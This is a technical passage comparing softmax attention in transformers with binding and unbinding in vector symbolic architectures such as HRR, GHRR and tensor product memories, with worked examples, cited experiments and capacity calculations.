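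The construction needs a block with at least as many rows, $m$, as there are tokens. Because the blocks are square, every query and key must also have at least that many components, whereas a standard head can use 128-component keys for a text of any length. At 4,096 tokens, a standard head's keys contain about 524,000 numbers, while a GHRR block contains 16.8 million. A block can superpose more than $m$ tokens, but their representations then overlap.

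A one-hot matrix has no inverse, because it erases every row of the token's block except one. Putting tokens in separate rows is therefore closer to listing them than to binding them to positions in a way that GHRR could undo.

The softmax is a bigger obstacle. Without it, the formula is linear attention, where $K^\dagger V$ is the memory of bound keys and values, and the query unbinds it. With a softmax between the two products, $K^\dagger V$ is never computed. The GHRR group concludes that binding by itself implements attention in their VSA, but this is true only of attention without softmax. Matching a standard transformer requires a softmax between the bindings, which is not a VSA operation.

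### How the GHRR transformer performed

The group replaced the attention mechanism of a transformer with its GHRR equivalent and trained both models to predict the next token on two small collections of English text, WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank. The two models had a comparable number of parameters. The position matrices were random and fixed in some versions and trained in others. The table gives perplexity, averaged over five runs, for the versions with fixed matrices:

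| Model | WikiText-2 | Penn Treebank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard transformer | 29.16 | 94.78 |
| GHRR, same position matrices everywhere | 27.54 | 93.93 |
| GHRR, different ones for queries, keys and values | 27.60 | 91.63 |
| GHRR, different ones for each head | 27.55 | 91.68 |
| GHRR, different in both respects | 27.56 | 91.58 |

Training the position matrices changed these figures by at most 0.15. Across all eight versions, the average improvement was 5.47% on WikiText-2 and 2.75% on the Penn Treebank. Standard deviations between runs were 0.23 or less, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvements.

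It is less clear that binding caused the improvement. The GHRR model applies its position matrices in every layer, while the original transformer adds a position signal once, before the first layer. On the Penn Treebank, the version with the same position matrices everywhere improved on the baseline by less than one point, and varying them between heads or between queries, keys and values added another two points, so much of the gain there depends on how the model encodes position. A better control would be a standard transformer that also encodes position in every layer, as rotary embeddings do.

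Dense position matrices also cause a problem for masking, because they make each row of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ a blend of all the tokens. The mask that normally hides later positions would leave later words mixed into the earlier rows. A model that predicts every word of a passage at once would need another way to keep later words from influencing each prediction.

The experiment suggests that a transformer with GHRR attention can learn to model language about as well as a small standard one. It used only one baseline and two small data sets, and because block size is coupled to text length, it is hard to predict how the design would do on long texts.

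### Binding what attention retrieves

Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, put the binding step after the softmax. In their TP-Transformer, each head computes a fourth vector besides the query, key and value. This role vector $r_t$ comes from the position that is asking, and the head multiplies it, component by component, with whatever it has retrieved:

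$$\bar v_t = \sum_j \alpha_{tj} v_j, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O\,(\bar v_t \odot r_t)$$

Each TP-Transformer head computes softmax attention as usual, then multiplies the retrieved value (the filler) by a role vector computed from the current token. The sum over heads is a superposition of these bound pairs. In the prompt "cup red hat blue cup", a standard head lacks this multiplication and returns "red" with almost no trace of the cup. A TP-Transformer head returns "red" multiplied by a vector computed from "cup", so its output can differ from the one for a red hat.

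Schlag and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two fractions, $(a/b)/(c/d)$ and $(a/d)/(c/b)$. Suppose $a$ attends to $b$ and $c$ attends to $d$ in the first layer of a simplified transformer, and another position attends equally to $a$ and $c$ in the second. That position receives a sum that $b$ and $d$ enter in the same way, so it would receive the same vector if $a$ had attended to $d$ and $c$ to $b$.

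For example, suppose the retrieved values for $b$ and $d$ are (2, 1) and (1, 3). Without roles, both fractions give the same sum, (3, 4). Now suppose $a$ has the role (1, 1) and $c$ has the role (1, −1). Multiplying the retrieved values elementwise by these roles before summing gives (2, 1) + (1, −3) = (3, −2) for the first fraction and (1, 3) + (2, −1) = (3, 2) for the second.

This works only if the roles belong to particular positions. If a role only meant "second argument of a division", $a$ and $c$ would have the same role and the ambiguity would return. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that a standard transformer can use additional heads, or the nonlinear steps between attention layers, to keep the two fractions apart, but they argue that it is uncertain how a network would learn to do so cleanly.

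The TP-Transformer uses the componentwise product because training with the full tensor product required too many resources. With 64 components per head, the full product would have 4,096 entries, and the componentwise product is its diagonal. The information kept by the diagonal depends on the choice of coordinates, as it does with the compression in HRR. But the TP-Transformer trains its value and role matrices with the componentwise product in place, so it can learn coordinates in which the diagonal keeps the information it needs.

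The test was the Mathematics Dataset, which contains 56 types of generated problems that the model reads and answers one character at a time. "Interpolation" problems resemble those in training, and "extrapolation" problems go beyond them, for example in size. All figures except the number of weights are percentages of answers with every character correct.

| Model | Weights | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
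| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 44.2 million | 79.54 | 53.28 |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.92 | 54.67 |
| TP-Transformer B | 43.0 million | 80.52 | 52.04 |
| TP-Transformer C | 30.0 million | 79.02 | 54.71 |

The full model set a new record, but it had 11% more weights than the standard transformer. Version B, which is slightly smaller than the standard model, gained one point on interpolation and lost more than one on extrapolation. Version C is more impressive because it roughly matched the standard transformer with a third fewer weights.

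The results behind these averages differ greatly between types of problem. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021), which analyses the published models, reports accuracies on mixed arithmetic of about 83% for the TP-Transformer and 61% for the standard transformer. These problems contain many nested fractions, where the binding argument predicts a benefit.

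The learned role vectors also seem to encode structural roles. Schlag and colleagues took role vectors from one head in the last encoder layer and sorted them into 20 clusters. Digits in numerators and denominators fell into different clusters. In a fraction of fractions, a number in the denominator of a denominator got the same role as a number in a numerator, which is mathematically correct. In another example, digits that were the second argument of a division sign attended to that sign.

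The TP-Transformer has no explicit unbinding step. A later layer could in principle undo a binding, because it also multiplies what it retrieves by its own role vectors, but the analysis of the roles does not establish whether any layer does. The role vector might instead be working as a gate, a learned vector that strengthens some components of a signal and weakens others. Schlag and colleagues note the similarity to gates. *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) applies the design to summarising text, again binding the attention outputs to role vectors before the feed-forward network.

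### Componentwise binding with an inverse

A componentwise product can be undone by dividing, except where the divisor is close to zero. Alam, Oberle and colleagues (2024), in *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture*, build a VSA on this operation, which they call Hadamard-derived linear binding (HLB). They start from HRR and replace the Fourier transform with the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which uses only additions and subtractions. After they also transform the inputs, the transforms cancel, and this leaves

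$$\text{bind}(x, y) = x \odot y, \qquad \text{unbind}(s, y) = s \odot \frac{1}{y}$$

If the memory holds several pairs, unbinding with $y_i$ returns $x_i$ plus a term $x_j y_j / y_i$ for every other pair $(x_j, y_j)$. As with the exact inverse in HRR, components of $y_i$ near zero would magnify this cross-talk. Alam and colleagues avoid this by drawing each component from one of two normal distributions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, so that the components have mean zero but few are near zero. The cosine between the retrieved vector and the correct one is then about $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ for $\rho$ stored pairs.

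The paper tests HLB inside trained networks, but not in attention. One test binds an image to a secret vector before an untrusted computer processes it, then unbinds the output. Averaged over five image data sets, accuracy was 77.2% with HLB and 67.1% with HRR. Alam and colleagues suggest that a simple product makes training easier because its gradients are simple. The TP-Transformer uses the same product, but nothing keeps the components of its role vectors away from zero, so some of what it binds may be impossible to recover.

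### Several inputs in one pass

In *MIMONets*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023) bind whole inputs instead of keys and values. They bind each input to its own random vector, add the bound inputs, run the network once on the sum and then unbind the separate results. They do this for speed, since one pass can process several inputs.

One image network binds with circular convolution and unbinds with a learned matrix for each input. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it scored 82.3% when processing two images at once and 78.4% with four, compared with 81.6% for a conventional network that processed them one at a time.

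Transformers are harder to adapt because of the attention scores. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be random vectors of ones and minus ones, and bind each input's queries and keys to its own vector by componentwise multiplication. The score between the superposed query and the superposed key is

$$(a_1 \odot q_1 + a_2 \odot q_2) \cdot (a_1 \odot k_1 + a_2 \odot k_2) \approx q_1 \cdot k_1 + q_2 \cdot k_2$$

The cross terms are close to zero because the signs are random, but the two useful scores are added into a single number. Suppose the first input has scores of 3 and 0 at two positions and the second has 0 and 3. The first input should put 95% of its weight on the first position, and the second input should put 95% on the second. The summed scores are 3 and 3, so both inputs spread their attention evenly. Later unbinding cannot undo this effect, which Menet and colleagues call blurring.

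Their MIMOFormer therefore uses the Performer, a form of linear attention whose feature map approximates the exponential. In the simpler half of the method, the layer adds the key-value outer products of all inputs into one matrix and reads it with the sum of their queries:

$$\Big( \sum_u \sum_j v_j^{(u)}\, \phi(k_j^{(u)})^\top \Big)\, \phi\Big( \sum_t q^{(t)} \Big) \approx \sum_u \sum_j v_j^{(u)} \exp\!\big( k_j^{(u)} \cdot q^{(u)} / \sqrt{n} \big)$$

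Here $u$ and $t$ index the inputs, $n$ is the number of components, and each key, value and query is already bound to its input's random vector. A key from one input is nearly perpendicular to a query from another, so each value gets a weight that depends almost entirely on its own input. The result is a sum of bound outputs, and multiplying it by $a_1$ again recovers the first output with some noise.

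This lets inputs share the computation for reading the matrix but not for building it. The other half of the method superposes keys and values so that inputs share the computation for building the matrix, and a grid combines the two halves. With $N$ inputs along each side of the grid, attention becomes about $N$ times as fast per input.

MIMOFormer uses two kinds of binding. The outer product binds keys to values, as in any linear attention, and the componentwise product binds each input to its label. The model replaces softmax with the Performer's approximation of it.

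On the Long Range Arena, a one-layer Performer averaged 60.9%. MIMOFormer scored 59.9% with $N = 2$ and 57.5% with $N = 4$, after a warm-up phase with fewer inputs. Running the feed-forward network in superposition as well saves more computation but lowered the $N = 4$ average to 47.8%.

Menet and colleagues also used two synthetic tasks that require a model to look something up earlier in the sequence, much like finding the colour of the cup. They compared MIMOFormer with DataMUX, an earlier method that superposes inputs but keeps softmax attention:

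| Model | Attention | Associative recall | Induction head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, one input | softmax | 98.48 | 100 |
| Performer, one input | linear | 96.32 | 31.58 |
| MIMOFormer, $N = 2$ | linear | 96.52 | 99.40 |
| DataMUX, two inputs | softmax | 20.04 | 6.06 |

The Performer's score on the second task varied greatly between runs, so MIMOFormer probably beat it because the Performer's training was unstable, not because superposition helped. DataMUX's failure is more informative, and Menet and colleagues attribute it to blurred attention scores. DataMUX had reportedly achieved high accuracy on language-understanding tasks with as many as 40 inputs at once, but they say none of those tasks requires attention layers.

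## Where softmax attention departs from binding algebra

Menet and colleagues blamed DataMUX's failure on the softmax, which merges attention scores that linear attention keeps apart. The softmax also breaks other rules that hold for HRR and tensor product memories, and two stored pairs are enough to show most of them. Let a head's cache hold the value (2, 1) under the key (1, 0) and the value (−1, 3) under the key (0, 1). The tensor product memory of the same pairs is

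$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

To keep the numbers simple, the scores below leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

### Pairs that share only a position

A model computes a key and its value from the same position in the text, and only that shared position links them in the cache. Adding the cache entries together loses this link. Suppose concatenating each key with its value gives (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, −1, 3), which sum to (1, 1, 1, 4). Swapping the two values would give the same sum, so the sum doesn't record which value belongs to which key, the same problem as with the red circle and the blue triangle.

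Outer products survive addition. With the values swapped, the memory would be

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which differs from $M$. A softmax head avoids the problem by never adding its entries together.

### Combining two stores

Retrieval from a VSA memory is additive. If $M_A$ and $M_B$ store two sets of pairs, then $(M_A + M_B)\,q = M_A q + M_B q$, so one can query the stores separately and add the results. Softmax attention over both sets instead gives

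$$o_{A \cup B} = \frac{Z_A\, o_A + Z_B\, o_B}{Z_A + Z_B}, \qquad Z_A = \sum_{j \in A} \exp(q \cdot k_j)$$

where $o_A$ and $o_B$ are the results for each set alone. The combined result is their average, weighted by the softmax denominators.

Suppose $A$ contains the first pair of the example and $B$ contains the second. A head that attends only to $A$ returns (2, 1) for every query, because a single entry gets all the weight. Likewise, a head that attends only to $B$ always returns (−1, 3). For the query (2, 0), the softmax denominators for $A$ and $B$ are 7.39 and 1, and attention over both sets returns (1.64, 1.24). The tensor product memories for $A$ and $B$ return (4, 2) and (0, 0), which add up to (4, 2).

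Storing every pair twice doubles the output of a tensor product memory but doesn't change the output of softmax attention. Subtracting a pair from $M$ leaves the contributions of the other pairs unchanged, while removing an entry from the cache raises the weights of all the others.

### A query that matches nothing

If both keys have a third component of zero and the query is (0, 0, 5), the query is perpendicular to both keys. Both scores are then 0, both weights are 0.5, and the head returns the average of the values, (0.5, 2). A tensor product memory returns the zero vector. An HRR memory returns noise that resembles nothing in the vocabulary, as when Plate asked what John ate and no match scored above 0.07. The average is harder to recognise as a failed lookup because its dot products with the two values are 3 and 5.5.

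*Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) points out that a softmax head has no easy way to output zero. Its weights must sum to one, so the output is close to zero only if the values that receive weight are close to zero or cancel out.

Trained transformers get around this with an attention sink, a fixed position, usually the first token, that receives most of a head's weight regardless of the text. In VSA terms, a sink is an extra stored pair whose filler is roughly zero and whose role matches every query moderately well. Suppose the example cache also has a sink with the value (0, 0) and a score of 5. If the other two keys score 0, the sink gets 98.7% of the weight and the output is close to zero, at (0.007, 0.027). If the first key scores 10, it gets 99.3% and the sink has little effect. The sink works as a threshold that a real match has to exceed. VSA clean-up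 needs a threshold for a similar reason, because choosing the most similar known vector always produces an answer, even when the input is noise.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks make a sink unavoidable. In the task it analyses, each sequence opens with a marker and contains one trigger token. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker, at the trigger and zero everywhere else. For a single layer of softmax attention to do this with vanishing error, every non-trigger position must put nearly all its attention weight on the marker. If a substantial share went to ordinary tokens instead, the value matrix would have to map those tokens to almost zero, and the model could then not return their average at the trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that a sink occurs at some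 position in at least one layer.

ReLU attention replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights add up to one. It solves the same task exactly without a sink. The small models that Ran-Milo trained behaved as the theorems predict. His proof requires only that the weights always add up to at least some positive constant and that a new key never raises the weight of an old one, so it doesn't depend on the exponential.

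The task is artificial, but Ran-Milo notes that other researchers have found heads like this in language models. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2-7B is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia text. The experiments in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also suggest that the normalisation causes the sink. Language models that used a sigmoid instead of the exponential, without normalisation, had no sink and predicted text about as well as ordinary ones. When the sigmoid weights had to add up to one, the sink returned.

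### The length of the query

A longer query sharpens softmax attention but only lengthens what a tensor product memory returns. The table shows both effects for multiples of the query (1, 0.5):

| Query | Tensor product memory | Softmax attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 2) |
| (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 2.5) | (0.87, 1.76) |
| (4, 2) | (6, 10) | (1.64, 1.24) |
| (20, 10) | (30, 50) | (2.00, 1.00) |

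As the softmax sharpens, the attention output moves from the plain average of the values to the value with the best-matching key. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proves that in the limit the output is exactly one of the values, and that its deviation from that value shrinks exponentially as the softmax approaches the limit.

### From a value back to its key

HRR and tensor product memories also work in reverse, since unbinding recovers either member of a pair. In the example, multiplying the transpose of $M$ by the first value gives

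$$M^\top \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is mostly the first key, (1, 0). The second component is cross-talk, because the two values have a dot product of 1.

A softmax head compares its query only with keys, so it can't look up a key from its value. In the prompt "cup red hat blue cup", the residual stream at "red" contains both "red" and a copy of "cup". The head described earlier finds the colour for a given object. Another head could do the reverse if its key matrix extracted the original word ("red") and its value matrix extracted the copy ("cup"). But the second head needs its own learned matrices, whereas in a VSA one bound pair serves both lookups.

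### Outputs confined to the values

Softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so every output of the example head lies on the line segment between (2, 1) and (−1, 3). With more values, the outputs lie in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the values. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) conjectures that this constraint makes networks less flexible during training, and reports that removing it made them less sensitive to training settings.

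A tensor product memory has no such limit. The query (1, −1) makes it return (3, −2), the first value minus the second. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) shows by a scaling argument that a softmax head can't compute this difference for all inputs. Scaling the whole input by $\alpha$ scales the values by $\alpha$, but it scales the scores, which are products of queries and keys, by $\alpha^2$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the weights become equal, so the output divided by $\alpha$ approaches the average of the original values instead of their difference.

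These limits apply to a single head. Two heads can together compute a difference if the output matrix of one reverses the sign. *Settling* (2026) also cautions that the nonlinear steps in a full transformer can map an average inside the hull to a point outside it.

The matrices around the softmax cause a different loss. In a model with a residual stream of 4,096 components and heads of 128, the product $W_V W_O$ has a rank of at most 128. It maps at least 3,968 of the 4,096 dimensions to zero, so two words that differ only in those dimensions become identical after the head has moved them. The loss occurs in $W_V$, which reduces 4,096 numbers to 128. $W_O$ maps those 128 numbers back to 4,096 and usually loses nothing. In HRR, by contrast, binding with a unitary vector preserves the whole filler.

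### Softmax as clean-up of the keys

Dhayalkar calls the softmax a "smooth unbinding operator". It arguably resembles clean-up more closely than unbinding, since it compares a vector with stored vectors and gives the most weight to the most similar one. A defender of the analogy could therefore describe attention as unbinding with a built-in clean-up step.

The order of the steps is different. Plate's method unbinds first and then compares the noisy filler with the known fillers, whereas a softmax head compares the query with the stored keys before reading the values.

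Under one condition, the head's order of steps is exactly clean-up followed by unbinding. Let the softmax replace the query with a blend of stored keys, $\hat q = \sum_j \alpha_j k_j$, and use this cleaned cue on the tensor product memory:

$$M \hat q = \sum_j \sum_m \alpha_m\, (k_j \cdot k_m)\, v_j$$

If the keys are perpendicular and have length one, only the terms with $j = m$ remain, and the result is $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, the output of softmax attention. This makes Dhayalkar's condition of nearly perpendicular keys precise.

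When the keys overlap, the equivalence fails. Change the second key to (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example with linear attention, and let the query be (10, 0). The order of operations now matters a great deal:

| Procedure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Unbind with the query, as Plate does before clean-up | (14, 28) |
| Clean the query, then unbind | (1.38, 2.81) |
| Softmax attention | (1.95, 1.04) |

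Only attention comes close to the first value, (2, 1). It reads values directly from a list, so overlap between keys affects the weights but doesn't create cross-talk between values.

VSAs can need a list too. Plate's clean-up searches one stored outside the memory vector, and *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) notes that this search can take longer than binding and unbinding. But his list contains fillers and stays the same for every memory, while a softmax head's list contains the keys of the current text. The head also doesn't clean the values. If an earlier layer wrote a mixture of "red" and "blue" at some position, a later head can retrieve that mixture perfectly and return it unchanged. Plate's clean-up would replace it with the exact vector for one of the colours, and Frady and colleagues stress that this step keeps errors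 from accumulating over a long computation. The closest step in a transformer is the output layer, which compares the final vector with one vector for each token in the vocabulary.

### Exponential scores from random phasors

There is a stronger reply, which starts by rewriting the exponential. Expanding the squared distance between a query and a key gives $|q-k|^2 = |q|^2 + |k|^2 - 2\,q \cdot k$, and therefore

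$$\exp(q \cdot k) = e^{|q|^2/2}\; e^{|k|^2/2}\; e^{-|q-k|^2/2}$$

The first factor depends only on the query, and the second only on the key. The last is a Gaussian kernel, which measures the similarity of the query and key. It equals one when the two are equal and decreases as the distance between them grows. It is the only factor that depends on both vectors, and VSAs have a standard way to approximate it.

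Draw $D$ random vectors $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_D$ whose components are independent normal numbers with mean zero and variance one. Then encode any vector $x$ as a list of phasors:

$$z(x) = \big(e^{i\omega_1 \cdot x}, \dots, e^{i\omega_D \cdot x}\big)$$

In FHRR, the similarity of $z(q)$ and $z(k)$ is the average cosine of their angle differences. Each difference is $\omega_r \cdot (q - k)$, which is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $|q-k|^2$. Its expected cosine is $e^{-|q-k|^2/2}$, the Gaussian kernel.

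This encoding is fractional power encoding for vectors. *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* (Yeung, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes how to give each component of $x$ its own base vector of phasors, raise that base vector to the power of the component, and bind the results. The distribution of the phasors' angles determines the shape of the similarity function. Angles drawn uniformly from the circle gave the sinc function for single numbers, and normally distributed angles give the Gaussian.

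Now put this into the numerator of the attention formula:

$$\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)\, v_j \;\approx\; \frac{e^{|q|^2/2}}{D}\, \mathrm{Re}\big[S\, z(q)\big], \qquad S = \sum_j v_j \big(e^{|k_j|^2/2}\, z(k_j)\big)^\dagger$$

The matrix $S$ is a sum of outer products, so it is a tensor product memory. Its fillers are the ordinary values, and its roles are phasor encodings of the keys, with longer keys stored more strongly. Multiplying $S$ by $z(q)$ is unbinding. The denominator of the softmax is the same sum with every value replaced by the number 1, so it needs only a single row, $s = \sum_j (e^{|k_j|^2/2}\, z(k_j))^\dagger$. The factors that depend only on the query cancel, which leaves

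$$o \approx \frac{\mathrm{Re}\big[S\, z(q)\big]}{\mathrm{Re}\big[s\, z(q)\big]}$$

*Random Feature Attention* (Peng, Pappas and colleagues, 2021) builds a working attention layer on this derivation, using sines and cosines instead of complex numbers and keeping a running sum for each of $S$ and $s$. In *Selective Rotary Position Embedding*, Movahedi, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) combine the length factor and the phasor in a single feature, $\exp(|x|^2/2 + i\omega \cdot x)$. They note that the match with softmax is exact only in the limit of infinitely many random features.

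The numerator of softmax attention is therefore unbinding, if one re-encodes the keys and queries with enough phasors. The division is still outside the algebra. It combines two read-outs and depends on the query, so the model can't do it when storing the pairs. As Frady and colleagues mention, some VSAs also normalise a superposition, but they rescale the stored vector itself, before any query arrives.

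### How the error grows with vector length

With a finite number of phasors, the similarity of two encoded vectors is only an estimate. Peng and colleagues quote its variance, which for normal numbers of variance one is

$$\frac{1}{2D}\big(1 - e^{-|q-k|^2}\big)^2$$

The error in the similarity estimate is zero when the query and key are equal. As the vectors move apart, its standard deviation approaches $1/\sqrt{2D}$, even as the true similarity approaches zero. Multiplying the estimate by $e^{|q|^2/2}\, e^{|k|^2/2}$ gives the attention score and scales the error by the same factor.

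Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, derived the resulting error for two encodings. One is the phasor encoding. The other, which their Performer model uses, replaces each phasor $e^{i\omega \cdot x}$ with a positive real number:

$$\exp(q \cdot k) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ e^{\omega \cdot q - |q|^2/2}\; e^{\omega \cdot k - |k|^2/2} \Big]$$

Their formulas give the following typical errors (root mean square) for 128 independent random vectors $\omega$. The lengths are those after dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and the query and key are equally long:

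| Length | Query and key | True value of $\exp(q \cdot k)$ | Error, phasors | Error, positive features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | identical | 2.72 | 0 | 1.76 |
| 1 | perpendicular | 1 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 1 | opposite | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | identical | 54.6 | 0 | about 14,400 |
| 2 | perpendicular | 1 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 2 | opposite | 0.018 | 3.4 | 0 |

For perpendicular vectors, both methods give usable estimates at length 1, but at length 2 their errors are several times the true value. Choromanski and colleagues also prove a bound on how many random vectors suffice for a given accuracy. In the phasor version, the bound grows roughly in proportion to $e^{2\ell^2}$ for vectors of length up to $\ell$, so going from length 1 to length 2 multiplies it by about 400. It doesn't depend on the length of the text, but it applies to each unnormalised score, not to the sum over a whole text.

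In the phasor version, this error is ordinary VSA cross-talk. Suppose the query equals one key and is perpendicular to another, and all three have length 3. The second key's true score is about 0.01% of the first's, but with 128 random vectors the noise in its estimate is about 6% of the first's score. Longer queries and keys reduce the true ratio but not the noise. With 999 such perpendicular keys, keeping the combined noise to 5% of the match would take about 200,000 random vectors, assuming independent errors and perpendicular values of equal length. Softmax attention suppresses non-matching pairs exponentially because it computes every score exactly, and that advantage is lost when the scores come from a finite sum of bound pairs. Bricken complained that the Hrrformer uses a noisy, indirect method to get dot products that attention computes directly. The same is true here, although this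 method at least provides a fixed-size memory that returns values.

The phasor estimates can also be negative, so the softmax denominator, which should be a sum of positive numbers, can be close to zero or negative. Choromanski and colleagues found that this made training unstable or impossible, which is why they introduced the positive features. These have small errors where the true score is small but are less accurate for strong matches, as the table shows. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) likewise concludes that such methods represent sharply peaked attention poorly.

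Peng and colleagues addressed the problem by rescaling every query and key to length one and learning how much to sharpen the scores. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, their smaller model with phasor features had a perplexity of 35.7, against 34.5 for softmax attention and 40.1 for the feature map of Katharopoulos and colleagues. Adding a gate that gradually reduces the weight of older pairs lowered the phasor model's perplexity to 32.7. These results show that the choice of encoding matters, and that a memory with phasor roles can perform much of the function of attention in a small language model.

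These models did not necessarily learn to imitate softmax attention. Peng and colleagues took two trained translation models, one with softmax attention and one with random feature attention, and swapped their attention functions without further training. Both had scored above 35 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. After the swap they scored 2.3 and 1.1, hardly better than untrained models. When Peng and colleagues then trained the converted softmax model with random features, its original attention weights were no more useful than random ones.

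Choromanski and colleagues had somewhat more success when they moved the weights of a trained transformer into a Performer. Its accuracy started at 0.07 but recovered after a small fraction of the original training. They attribute the initial drop to small errors that grow from layer to layer. On protein sequences, their Performer matched the accuracy of exact softmax attention, but a version that did not approximate the softmax was more accurate than both.

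### Encoding or structure

The phasor derivation separates departures that a different encoding of the keys removes from those that it leaves in place:

| Property of a softmax head | With phasor-encoded keys | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It forms no bound pairs | $S$ is a sum of bound pairs | encoding |
| A longer query retrieves something else | a longer query is a different cue | encoding |
| It can't get from a value to its key | $S$ allows this | encoding |
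| Results from two stores don't add up | numerators and denominators add up separately, but their quotients don't | structural |
| A query without a match returns an average | unchanged | structural |
| Outputs lie among the values | unchanged, apart from estimation errors | structural |
| $W_V W_O$ discards information | unchanged | structural |

Query length is the most surprising entry in the encoding group. Doubling a query doubles every angle in $z(q)$, which is the same as binding $z(q)$ to itself. In the phasor memory, a query of twice the length is therefore a different cue rather than a stronger version of the same one, and one would expect it to retrieve something different. The phasor memory can also recover a key from its value. Multiplying $S$ on the left by a value returns mainly the phasor role of the matching key, as long as the other values are nearly perpendicular to that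 value and their keys aren't much longer than the matching key. Clean-up can then identify the key. The algebra permits this operation, but no softmax head performs it.

Three of the four structural departures come from the division in softmax. Without it, a head could write almost nothing by giving every key a score of −10, because each value would then have a weight of only about 0.00005. The division rescales these weights to sum to one. It also keeps outputs inside the convex hull of the values and prevents the results from separate stores from adding up. The fourth departure, the information loss in $W_V W_O$, does not come from the division. A linear attention head has the same matrices and still performs exact tensor-product unbinding on the keys and values it computes. The loss limits what a head can store and pass on, but it is not a reason to reject the description of its retrieval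 as unbinding.

The division is simple to implement. Appending a 1 to every value puts $S$ and $s$ into a single memory, and the model then divides the result of unbinding by its last component. This changes the length of the retrieved vector but not its direction, so it would not affect a clean-up step that compared only directions. Length matters in a transformer because the retrieved vector is added to a residual stream, where its effect depends on its length relative to everything else in the stream.

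A softmax head is equivalent to an infinitely wide tensor product memory followed by a division. It can compute the exact result from a finite cache because it never forms that memory.

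## How many pairs a fixed vector, a matrix and a key-value cache can hold

A key-value cache grows with every new pair, while an HRR vector and a tensor product matrix stay the same size and get noisier. The amount of noise follows from the fact that the dot product of two random unit vectors with $d$ components has mean zero and variance $1/d$.

### The noise from a thousand pairs

Suppose a memory stores $N$ pairs of random unit vectors, and the keys are unitary, so that binding preserves length. Unbinding an HRR memory $s$ with the first key gives

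$$k_1^* \circledast s = v_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{N} k_1^* \circledast k_j \circledast v_j$$

Every term in the sum is a unit vector pointing in an unrelated direction, so it adds $1/d$ to the variance of the score that clean-up computes for any candidate value. The standard deviation of the scores is therefore $\sqrt{(N-1)/d}$.

In the matrix, each wrong value enters the result multiplied by the dot product of its key with the first key. This dot product has variance $1/d$, and so does the wrong value's dot product with a candidate. Each of the $N-1$ wrong values therefore adds noise of variance $1/d^2$ to the candidate's score. The total noise has standard deviation $\sqrt{N-1}/d$, which is smaller than in HRR by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$.

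With 1,000 pairs and 128 components, the right value scores 1 on average in both memories. The cross-talk has a standard deviation of 2.8 in HRR and 0.25 in the matrix. For wrong candidates, chance similarities between the vectors raise the matrix's standard deviation slightly, to 0.26 for a value that was never stored and 0.28 for one stored with another key.

For softmax attention, let each score be 12 times the cosine between query and key. A head computes roughly this if the components of its queries and keys are typically around one in size. Before normalization, the matching key has a weight of $e^{12}$, or about 163,000. The 999 other keys have an average weight of $e^{144/256}$, or 1.76, and add up to about 1,750, so the right value receives 98.9% of the total weight.

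The table assumes that clean-up chooses among the 1,000 stored values and treats their scores as independent and normally distributed.

| Store | Numbers stored | Deviation of wrong scores | Length of the noise | Right value chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRR, 128 components | 128 | 2.8 | 31.6 | 0.3% |
| Matrix, 128 × 128 | 16,384 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 65% |
| HRR, 16,384 components | 16,384 | 0.25 | 31.6 | 78% |
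| Key-value cache with softmax | 256,000 | 0.09 | 0.0006 | over 99.9% |

Much of the difference is size. An HRR vector with as many numbers as the matrix has the same cross-talk, and it does slightly better in clean-up because its longer value vectors overlap less by chance. (The 1,000 candidates then contain 16.4 million numbers, although Kleyko and colleagues note that a program can often regenerate such a list instead of storing it.)

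Softmax attention returns a nearly clean vector because the exponential shrinks the wrong values before the head adds them up. A 506 × 506 matrix has about as many numbers as the cache, and its cross-talk of 0.06 would let clean-up find the right value almost every time, but the vector it returns still contains noise 1.4 times as long as the value. In HRR the noise is 31.6 times as long as the value, however many components the vectors have. The noise matters because a transformer adds the returned vector to the residual stream without any clean-up.

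The cache needs more storage for each added pair. With 16,384 numbers, it can hold 64 pairs and no more, whereas a matrix of the same size could store a 65th pair and become slightly noisier.

### Capacity formulas for random vectors

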